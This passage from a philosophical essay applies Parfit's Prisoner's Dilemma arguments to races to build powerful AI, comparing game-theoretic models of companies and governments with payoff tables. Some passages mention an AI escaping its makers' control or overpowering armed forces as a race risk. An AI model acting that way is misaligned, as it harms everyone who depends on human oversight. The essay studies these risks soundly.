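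An example in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* casts doubt on the idea that a company has a duty to its fellow citizens to race. After a plane crash on a remote island, a rescue ship has room for only some of the survivors. If it is a naval ship, its crew may have good reason to take their own country's citizens first, because the navy is an institution that those citizens share. The crew of a fishing boat from the same country should take the survivors who most need help. A private AI company is more like the fishing boat, unless it is working for the government.

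Companies can still be in Parfit's situation when the stakes are lower. Suppose each company releases a product with too little testing because this is better for its own investors, and the resulting faults make customers distrust all the companies. Every company's investors may then lose, even though every manager did his duty to them. But if racing endangers people's lives, a manager cannot plausibly claim that M required him to race.

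### Better us than them

People at an AI company may think that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it should be them, because they would be more careful. They can think this without favouring their own people. Two companies that reason this way both want powerful AI to arrive safely for everyone, so their aim is agent-neutral.

Being unselfish would not be enough to make it so. Parfit notes that pure altruists, who give no weight to their own interests, can face their own version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each wants to benefit everyone except himself, so each has a different aim. The two companies want the same thing, but they may still race if they disagree about which of them is safer. Suppose company A makes these estimates of the chance that powerful AI will turn out well for everyone:

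| | B races | B restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 50% | 80% |
| **A restrains itself** | 40% | 70% |

A thinks its racing raises the chance of a good result by 10 percentage points, whatever B does. B's estimates mirror A's, so B thinks the world would be safest if B raced alone. Both therefore race, and both believe the chance of a good result is now 50%, when it would have been 70% if neither had raced.

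This is consistent with Parfit's proof that an agent-neutral theory such as consequentialism (C) cannot be directly self-defeating. In his sense, people successfully follow C only if they do what will *in fact* make the outcome best. Suppose the two companies are equally careful, and the chance of a good result is really 60% if either races alone and 50% if both race. When both race, either could have increased the chance to 60% by holding back, so neither has successfully followed C. Suppose instead that A's estimates are correct. Then A was right to race, given that B was racing, but B could have increased the chance from 50% to 80% by holding back. In both cases at least one company tried to follow C and failed, and the proof does not cover such failures.

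If C tells people to do what is best according to their own evidence, which is all they have to go on, the proof no longer works, because it requires everyone to rank the outcomes in the same order. A and B rank them differently, since each puts the outcome in which it alone races at the top. This version of C can lead both companies to a result that each considers worse than mutual restraint. It comes close to being self-defeating in Budolfson's sense, which depends on what people can foresee when they choose.

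Parfit's revised morality would not help these companies, because it asks people to stop giving priority to their own, and neither company is giving such priority. They need better evidence about each other. If both learned that they were equally careful, each would see that it could improve the result by holding back, whatever the other did. Independent tests of both companies' systems could therefore end this race, but they would not end a race between governments that each correctly judged that racing was better for its own citizens.

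Good evidence may be hard to accept, however. A company's leaders chose to work there and stand to gain money and prestige if it wins, so they are poor judges of whether it is the safest. The disagreement may also be about values, since two governments might agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whose political system would be better for the world. They would then be following different impartial moralities, so their race would not show that either morality is self-defeating.

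### What the racers say they want

Official statements often combine these motives. In an executive order of January 2025, President Trump made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The last two are benefits to Americans in particular, so the order fits M fairly well, though it also expresses a wish to be first. China's State Council set a similar goal in 2017, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese government used more impartial language in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, calling for AI that improves the well-being of humanity and for all countries to have equal rights to develop it.

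The companies' statements are closer to "better us than them". OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic called its strategy a "calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others who care less about safety.

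Such statements are weak evidence of a party's motives, since a company that wanted only profit would also have reason to sound public-spirited. How a party would act if its motives conflicted would be better evidence. A company that cared only about AI arriving safely would be content to lose to a rival it believed to be safer. OpenAI's charter contains a promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to success first. But OpenAI has to judge which rivals qualify, so it could stay in the race because it wrongly believes it is more careful than they are. A government that cared only about its citizens' safety would likewise accept a foreign plan that protected them better than racing would, even if its own country then came second.

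## Whether an AI race has the payoffs the argument needs

A government that cares only about its citizens' safety doesn't always protect them best by racing. If powerful AI is dangerous enough, they may be safest when nobody races. In a race between two governments, either both race, neither does, or only one of them does, which gives four possible outcomes. Parfit's argument applies only if these outcomes rank in a particular order for each government's people. They must actually rank that way, even if officials believe they do, because agents successfully follow common-sense morality, M, only when they do what in fact best achieves its aims.

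### Four rankings

| Game | Outcomes for a government's own people, best first | What it should do under M |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | It races alone; both restrain; both race; the other races alone | Race, whatever the other does |
| **Trust dilemma** | Both restrain; it races alone; both race; the other races alone | Restrain itself if the other does, race if the other races |
| **Deadlock** | It races alone; both race; both restrain; the other races alone | Race, whatever the other does |
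| **Harmony** | Both restrain; it races alone; the other races alone; both race | Restrain itself, whatever the other does |

Self-defeat is certain only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both governments race if they successfully follow M, and both peoples end up worse off than if neither had raced. In Deadlock both governments also race, but both peoples gain by it. In Harmony both governments hold back, which achieves M's aims as well as anything could.

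A trust dilemma can end with both governments holding back or with both racing. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. If both governments hold back, neither could have done better for its people by racing, so both have successfully followed M. The same is true if both race, since neither could have done better by stopping alone, but the result is much worse. M therefore has the fault that Parfit called indeterminacy, which he considered less serious than self-defeat. His revised morality, R, would not help here, because under R a government should hold back if it expects the other to do so, and in a trust dilemma it should already do that under M.

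Most writers on AI races discuss a state's self-interest, not its moral duties. Their models still bear on M as long as the payoffs measure how the state's people fare. A state's interests can differ from its people's, since a ruling party might gain from a victory that left its citizens no better off.

### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early and influential model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a level of capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains as how quickly the team could finish if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a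 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The laggard would therefore be willing to cut its own safety to (1 − *e*)*s* to win. The leader can be safer than that by at most Δ and still stay in front, so it chooses *s* = (1 − *e*)*s* + Δ, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80%. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

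Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more enmity between teams, or more teams, can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind can tell how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

The model's payoffs favour racing in one respect, because they treat disaster as no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. When *e* is 1, a team is indifferent between a rival's safe victory and a catastrophe that destroys both teams. Someone who thinks human extinction would be worse for a country than coming second needs a different model.

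### Why a state might not want to race alone

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but argue that if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state that wins.

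One danger is war. A nuclear power that expected a rival's AI to disable its deterrent would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not see what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win themselves, in which case its own victory would be in doubt. Another danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to overpower a rival superpower's armed forces could presumably overpower its maker's too, and the sudden growth in ability that would give a state a decisive advantage would also make the system hardest to control. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. This danger matters especially for M, because the winning state's own people could lose their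 freedom.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody raced than race alone, but may race out of fear. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which would leave Americans either at China's mercy or facing an AI that China could not control. If the American government regards these disasters as equally bad, it will race, since 10% is less than 20%. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%.

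The example assumes that states care only about survival. Winning is then worth no more to them than a world where nobody races, so even a small risk makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint. But under M, the medicines, wealth and security that a government's people might gain from winning also count. If those benefits are large enough, a government might do better for its people by racing alone, and the case could become a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

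*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, includes the value of winning in the payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and each side's payoff is 0. A side that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each has an equal chance. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains *W* and the loser loses *W*. With probability *p*, the winner loses control and both sides suffer a disaster of size *D*.

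For example, let *W* be 10 and *D* be 90. The results for one side's people are then:

| Chance of losing control | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | The other races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 |
| **20%** | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of disaster this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because racing alone beats mutual restraint. At 20% it is a trust dilemma, because racing alone is worse than mutual restraint but racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. The game changes from one to the other when the expected gain from winning, (1 − *p*)*W*, equals the expected loss from disaster, *pD*, which happens when *p* is *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

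These risks are not extreme by the standards of the people building AI, since according to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If they are right, and if the disaster would kill nearly everyone, it is hard to see how a race to superintelligence between evenly matched states could be a Prisoner's Dilemma. One reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, because the winner could shape the whole future by its own values, but conceded that real decision-makers don't reason that way. However, a government following M might count the lives that winning would save at home. If powerful AI would soon save many citizens from fatal diseases, *W* could be much larger than it would be from military advantage alone.

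In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute two of the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma model of a race to AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. In the view they attribute to those who favour racing, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They argue that a race would be worse than this because it raises the risks of war, misuse and loss of control, so they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. They also doubt that a lone racer could turn its lead into domination, since a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and an AI that improved very quickly might escape everyone's control. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

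They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense that racing no longer does better whatever the rival does. On their revised figures, a state facing a restrained rival gets 3 whether it races or holds back, while a state facing a rival that races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but a small difference matters here, because holding back is the better reply to a restrained rival only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. Their arguments may well justify such a reduction.

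### How much danger is enough

A model from the research organisation RAND gives a general condition. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is sure to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

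(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone, before counting the cost.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country at the baseline pace has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating rival. If accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 15, each country can expect 60 when neither accelerates and 45 when both do. A country that accelerates alone can expect 69 and its rival can expect 36, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If accelerating lowers the payoff by 30, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 54, so it would prefer that neither did.

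On the same figures, when the cost is 15, the governments face a Prisoner's Dilemma only if M gives a government's own people more than 4.3 times as much weight as foreigners. A government that accelerates alone gains 9 for its own people and takes 39 from the other people, so it needs that much partiality to justify accelerating. If the other government accelerates, joining in gains its own people 24 and takes 24 from the other people, so even a slight priority for its own people justifies it. A government that gives its own people twice as much weight as foreigners should therefore restrain itself if the other does, and accelerate if the other accelerates. Each people's welfare still follows the pattern of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but under this moderate version of M the governments face a trust dilemma, and self-defeat is no longer certain.

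Abraham and colleagues assume that one country accelerating is enough to create all the danger. A second country that accelerates therefore adds no danger, which is why in their model a country always does best to race if its rival is racing. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. In the invented race among five governments, by contrast, each additional racer increased the danger. If a second racer adds enough danger, a government may do better for its people by holding back even when its rival doesn't.

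Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this possibility. In their model two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and the results depend on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in such things as computing power and research.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
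- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, measured against a safe victory worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability decides who wins.

Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced and at zero if the winner paused. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance. Those answers concern the danger of advanced AI in general, not how much of it a pause would remove, so the 15% is better understood as an assumption than as a measurement. Pausing here means developing AI slowly and safely, not giving it up, because one of the two states eventually wins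 even when both pause.

To see how the model works, suppose that the two states are level, that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5. Racing gives a state an advantage of 0.15/σ, or 1.5, over a paused rival, and this raises its chance of winning to 1/(1 + *e*^−1.5), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. That is about 82%. Its expected payoff is then

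0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This equals 0.5 when *C* is about 1.59. If catastrophe is worse than that, a state whose rival pauses does better to pause as well. A similar calculation shows that when *C* exceeds about 8.86, a state does better to pause even if its rival races. Three values of *C* give three different games:

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | The other races alone |
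|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| **5** | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| **10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It falls in a region that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, where the only stable outcome is for both states to race. When *C* is 5, the race falls in the region they call Trust, and when *C* is 10, it falls in Safe Harmony. Their fourth region, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. The two thresholds fall if losing is less terrible, because less is at stake. With *W* at 0.7 instead of 1, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because cutting corners is less likely to bring victory. With σ at 0.2, they are about 0.8 and 2.2.

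The lower thresholds are easy to exceed. At the threshold of 1.59, a state considers the loss from a safe defeat to a catastrophe only about 1.6 times as large as the gain from a safe defeat to a safe victory. If catastrophe meant the death of most of its people, *C* would surely be higher. So if racing carries a 15% risk that a pause would remove, two evenly matched governments that follow M are probably not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

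Lowering the risk has a limited effect in this model because a state gains speed only by cutting safety, so a smaller risk also brings a smaller advantage. If racing carries a 1% risk, it raises a state's chance of beating a paused rival from 50% to about 52%, and the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if *C* is below about 3.8. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a lone racer is certain to win however small the risk, so with a 1% risk the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma unless disaster is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. The two models differ on whether a small risk can give a state a large lead. If the leader in AI can gain years on its rivals by taking slightly less care, the race is much more likely to be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

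Governments may also be able to bring about harmony. Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that shared investment in safety becomes more valuable as more parties take part, which makes it possible to design arrangements under which each party does best by cooperating, whatever the others do.

Models with other assumptions give similar results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create the conditions for cooperation in a race. The economist Li Gan summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race for ever if the risk is low but cannot if it is high.

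*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models several AI companies that choose how fast to go and divide their computing power among customers, safety and research on more capable models. The race begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Each company races because it gains the whole advantage of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger it adds. Adding companies makes each of them race harder.

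These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that competition drives real companies. It does show that if they race this fast despite such danger, impatience and shared risk are not enough to explain it. At racing speed, another month's delay would reduce the total hazard by about 0.083, and without a prize for coming first the companies would refuse the delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than about 0.0075. Such companies would all serve their owners badly by racing. But M seldom requires managers to endanger strangers for their shareholders' sake, so the example counts for less against M than a race between governments would.

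### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a treaty between the United States and China would be very unstable. A state that fell a few months behind might stay behind for good, so each would be tempted to break away from the treaty. The writer Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons, keep them and threaten to retaliate if attacked. But if a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and controls it, the other country has no time to build one in response. Ash concludes that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes both men as opponents of its view.

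Fear of losing does not by itself produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that essay's model, whether a side would rather race alone than have nobody race depends on the value of winning and on how likely and how bad a disaster would be. It does not depend on how bad losing would be, because the side does not lose to its rival in either case. This holds even for someone who thinks a rival's victory would be worse than the disaster.

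But fear of losing does increase how much a government needs to trust its rival. Take the case with a 20% risk of disaster, in which winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. A government does better for its people by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will do the same. If losing is worth −50, it needs to be more than 71% confident. Katzke and Futerman point out that states need less confidence when mutual restraint is much better than mutual racing, so they think an agreement could survive on imperfect information. But the confidence a state needs also depends on the harm of holding back while its rival races, and a state that expects conquest if it loses may need far more assurance than one that expects a decade of weak exports.

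Some officials may also rank the outcomes in a way that leaves little room for assurance. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a contest in which each side regards losing its sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the prospect of destruction no longer deters it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that such thinking could lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. A government may choose such a risk for itself more easily than for its citizens. Most people living under a hostile foreign power would still prefer to be alive, and M gives the government the aim that its people fare well, not that their state survive whatever the harm to them. The government also couldn't easily justify imposing such a risk on people in countries that aren't racing.

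Aschenbrenner also argues, more hopefully, that if the United States led by a comfortable margin, it could use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In that case racing early might make AI safer than holding back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety. The paper's "triple risk" consists of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI, and they think a policy of racing gives too little weight to all three.

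The argument for racing is stronger if the risk is small. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing costs only 4 because the winner's inventions benefit everyone, and disaster would still cost 90. If the risk of disaster is below about 3%, each side's people do better on average when both race than when neither does. This is Deadlock, and the race harms nobody's interests on the whole. Between about 3% and 10% it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 10% it is a trust dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore arises only in a middle range, where the danger is great enough to make everyone racing worse than no one racing, but not so great that no one would want to race alone. The five governments were in such a range too.

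Racing may have benefits besides the prize. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between great powers more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. If Kreps is right, mutual racing is less bad than it is in most of these models, and Deadlock covers more cases.

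It also matters whether the rival is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that claims that China is seeking lasting dominance come almost entirely from American sources. But in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a company's plan, not the government's, but a rival government may act before it learns how much the two differ. In a trust dilemma, an American government that raced because it wrongly expected China to race would not be successfully following M, since China would have held back and Americans would have been safer if their government had too.

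### Leaders and laggards

Most of these calculations assume that the two sides are equally likely to win. A side with a clear lead may gain from racing even when everyone races. Take the earlier case with a 5% risk, where winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and disaster costs 90, but suppose that one side wins 80% of the time when both race:

| | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | The other races alone |
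|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader's people** | 0 | 5 | 1.2 | −14 |
| **Laggard's people** | 0 | 5 | −10.2 | −14 |

Each government does better for its own people by racing, whatever the other does. When both race, the leader's people end up better off than if neither had raced, and the laggard's people end up much worse off. M is not collectively self-defeating here, because universal obedience to it does not set back the aims of *each*: the leader's aims are better achieved. An impartial observer would still condemn the race, because it harms the laggard's people far more than it benefits the leader's. But Parfit's argument is supposed to appeal to people who favour their own, and the leader could reply that its own people have done well. The leader's people stop gaining from the race only when the risk rises above 6.25%.

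Whether a leader can gain in this way depends on what it would give up by holding back. In the table, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so the leader's advantage gains it nothing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that pauses along with its rival is still the likely winner. If both race instead, the leader's chance of winning is the same but there is an added risk of catastrophe, so the leader never does better than it would under a mutual pause. A real agreement might have either effect, or might give the laggard time to catch up. A leader following M therefore has more reason to accept rules that slow everyone equally than a halt that lets others catch up, while a laggard may want the opposite.

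A race sometimes leaves only the leader worse off. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader would be certain to win if both teams took full precautions. With complete enmity, the laggard values a safe defeat at 0, the same as a disaster, so it is no worse off when a race makes disaster likely.

Roussel and colleagues find something similar in the world they call Subversion. With σ at 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused. If the cost of catastrophe is 2.5, the frontrunner does better to pause whatever the laggard does, because its lead makes victory likely and racing would put that victory at risk. The laggard does better to race whatever the frontrunner does, because it will probably lose otherwise. So if each does what is best for its own people, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Compared with a mutual pause, this lowers the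 frontrunner's expected payoff from 0.88 to 0.48 and raises the laggard's from 0.12 to 0.18.

Some experimental evidence supports this picture of the laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development offered speed and a chance to catch up, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier moves. The result is only suggestive about states, because players in a game do not carry a government's responsibilities, but it does not depend on assuming that people calculate their interests perfectly.

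Governments may also disagree about who is ahead, since AI programmes are hard to compare and each side has reasons to hide its best work. Suppose two evenly matched governments each believe they have an 80% chance of winning. With a 5% risk of disaster, each would expect the race to leave its people 1.2 better off than mutual restraint would. In fact, both peoples could expect to end up 4.5 worse off than under mutual restraint, and the governments would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing it.

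## Whether one party's restraint changes what the others do

Parfit's argument depends on his third condition, that what each agent does will not affect what the others do. If a government's racing would lead its rivals to race too, that government might do better for its own people by holding back. Common-sense morality, M, would then require restraint without being revised.

Parfit doubted that nations often meet this condition. Many writers have called the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union a Prisoner's Dilemma. Parfit thought this might be right about secret research, because each country had to decide whether to develop a new weapon before it learned what the other had decided. He doubted that it was right about building and deploying weapons, since each country could see the other doing so. He also questioned whether progress in research would by itself let either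 country dictate to the other. And because the two faced similar decisions repeatedly, what one did this year could affect what the other did the next.

He had the same doubt about other small groups, including business corporations and trade unions, because one member's choice may influence enough of the others that nobody can be sure which choice is better for that member. He wrote that such cases resemble a true dilemma but "lack the central feature".

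Few parties lead the race to build powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), in which the organisers of a simulation game describe what they learned from it, attributes this partly to the enormous computing power that the most advanced models require. But secret research may matter more in AI than it did in the Cold War, because a company can use a new model internally as soon as it has trained it, whereas a country that has designed a missile still has to build and deploy it.

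### How much influence is enough

In the five-government race, a government that races gains 1.5 for its own people if the others' choices stay the same. Its people lose 1 for each other government that races. They therefore still gain 0.5 if its racing leads one other government to race, but lose 0.5 if it leads two others to race. Under M, it should hold back if at least two others would copy its choice, even if it cares nothing for foreigners.

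Under Parfit's revised morality, R, a government in Adams's version should hold back if it expects at least two others to do so, for whatever reason. Under the unrevised morality, M, those two must hold back *because* this government does. If they would hold back in any case, a government that follows M should take advantage of them and race.

A government can rarely be sure how others will respond. Suppose that its racing raises the probability that each of the other four races by *q*. It can then expect 4*q* additional racers, so restraint is better for its people if 4*q* is greater than 1.5, or *q* is greater than 0.375. For example, if each of the others has a 20% chance of racing when this government holds back and a 60% chance when it races, its people gain 1.5 from its own racing and lose 1.6, on average, from the others' response.

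With *n* governments, benefit *b* and cost *d*, the general condition is

*q* > (*b* − *d*) / ((*n* − 1)*d*).

The threshold of 0.375 is 1 divided by about 2.7, the weight that a government had to give its own people to justify racing. Both numbers are ratios of the same gain and harm. A racer gains 1.5 for its own people and does the other four peoples a total harm of 4. The other four governments would do its people the same total harm if they all raced in response. So the more partial a government would have to be to justify racing, the less influence it needs for restraint to be better for its own people.

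A government's restraint may also lead a rival to speed up, because the rival now has a better chance of winning. Restraint is then worse for the government's people than if nobody had responded. Governments that tend to make the same choices also don't necessarily influence each other. If all five race because they have read the same alarming report, none of them has influenced the others.

### A race with many rounds

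The simplest way for governments to influence one another is to choose repeatedly and respond to what the others did before. Suppose the race among the five governments has many rounds, with the same gains and losses in each. All five begin by holding back. If they discover that one has raced, they all race in every later round.

Now suppose one government races secretly and the others discover this after *L* rounds. Its people gain 1.5 in each of those rounds. After that they lose 2.5 in every round, whereas they would have stayed at 0 if their government had held back. Whether racing secretly is worth it depends on how much weight, *w*, the government gives the next round compared with the present one.

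On the theories of self-interest that Parfit discusses, a later event should count for less if it is less likely to happen, but not merely because it is later. If we apply the same rule to a government's concern for its people, *w* is the chance of another round. A weight of 0.8 then means that each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last.

Over the whole race, racing secretly brings the government's people

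1.5(1 + *w* + … + *w*<sup>*L*−1</sup>) − 2.5(*w*<sup>*L*</sup> + *w*<sup>*L*+1</sup> + …) = (1.5 − 4*w*<sup>*L*</sup>) / (1 − *w*).

Holding back brings them 0. Restraint is therefore at least as good for them when *w*<sup>*L*</sup> is at least 1.5/4, or 0.375. This is the same threshold as before, because all four of the other governments respond, but the response counts for less the longer it takes to come. With a weight of 0.8, the results are:

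| Rounds before the others discover the racer | *w*<sup>*L*</sup> | Total result for the racer's own people |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.80 | −8.5 |
| **2** | 0.64 | −5.3 |
| **3** | 0.51 | −2.7 |
| **4** | 0.41 | −0.7 |
| **5** | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| **6** | 0.26 | 2.3 |

Restraint can last if racing would go undetected for four rounds, but not for five. If each round lasts three months, the other governments have a year to discover a secret project. With a weight of 0.9 they have nine rounds, and with a weight of 0.5 they have only one. If the weight is below 0.375, a government does better for its people by racing even if the others discover it after one round.

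The others don't always need to race forever in response. With a weight of 0.8, one round of racing by everyone is enough to deter a government that they would catch after one round. They need four rounds if they would catch it after three, and nine if they would catch it after four. Slower detection therefore requires a longer response, which also harms the governments that kept to their restraint.

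If all five hold back on these terms, and would catch a racer soon enough, each is doing what is best for its own people. But if each expects the others to race in every round whatever it does, each does best to do the same. So repetition gives the race the structure of a trust dilemma, in which M is indeterminate but not self-defeating. Parfit made a similar point about the self-interest theory. He thought repeated cases raised only an "internal question" for that theory, about how people can best pursue their own interests.

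Once the others are racing, each government does better for its own people by racing too, so its duty to them supports carrying out the threat to race. But doing so would also endanger people in countries that have never raced. If M forbids governments to impose grave risks on foreigners, a government that follows M may be unable to make the threat, which would give a less scrupulous rival less reason to hold back.

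### How the dilemma can return

A response deters a racer only if the others are still able to make it. Suppose there is a chance, *f*, that a secret racer will gain a decisive lead before the others discover it, after which nothing they do can affect its people, who go on gaining 1.5 in every round. Restraint is then at least as good for the government's own people only if

(1 − *f*)*w*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 0.375.

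With a weight of 0.8 and discovery after four rounds, a chance of just over 8% of gaining a decisive lead makes secret racing worthwhile. If the others would discover the racer after one round, the chance must exceed 53%. These figures assume that a decisive lead is worth no more per round than the racer was already gaining. If it is worth more, smaller chances are enough.

Such a lead is more likely if AI improves suddenly. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability. If progress were gradual, other states could develop their own systems and keep up. States could then go on responding to one another, and M may favour restraint. If one final leap decides the race, the decision to attempt it resembles the choice of Parfit's two prisoners, since nobody can respond afterwards.

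Knowing when the race will end also undermines restraint. If everybody knows that the tenth round is the last, nobody can respond to what happens in it, so each government should race in that round. Then holding back in the ninth round cannot secure restraint in the tenth, so each should race in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice nobody knows when a race to powerful AI will end, which gives the parties some reason to keep cooperating, but that reason weakens as the end approaches. If the chance of another round falls to 30%, even discovering after one round that a party has raced is too late to deter racing.

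Secrecy makes *L* larger. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large for a state to keep secret. This is plausible for data centres and chips. But restraint also includes careful testing, and outsiders may find it harder to see whether a company has cut its testing from three months to one. A party might therefore be able to trust a rival not to start a huge new project, but be unable to trust it to take enough care with its existing ones.

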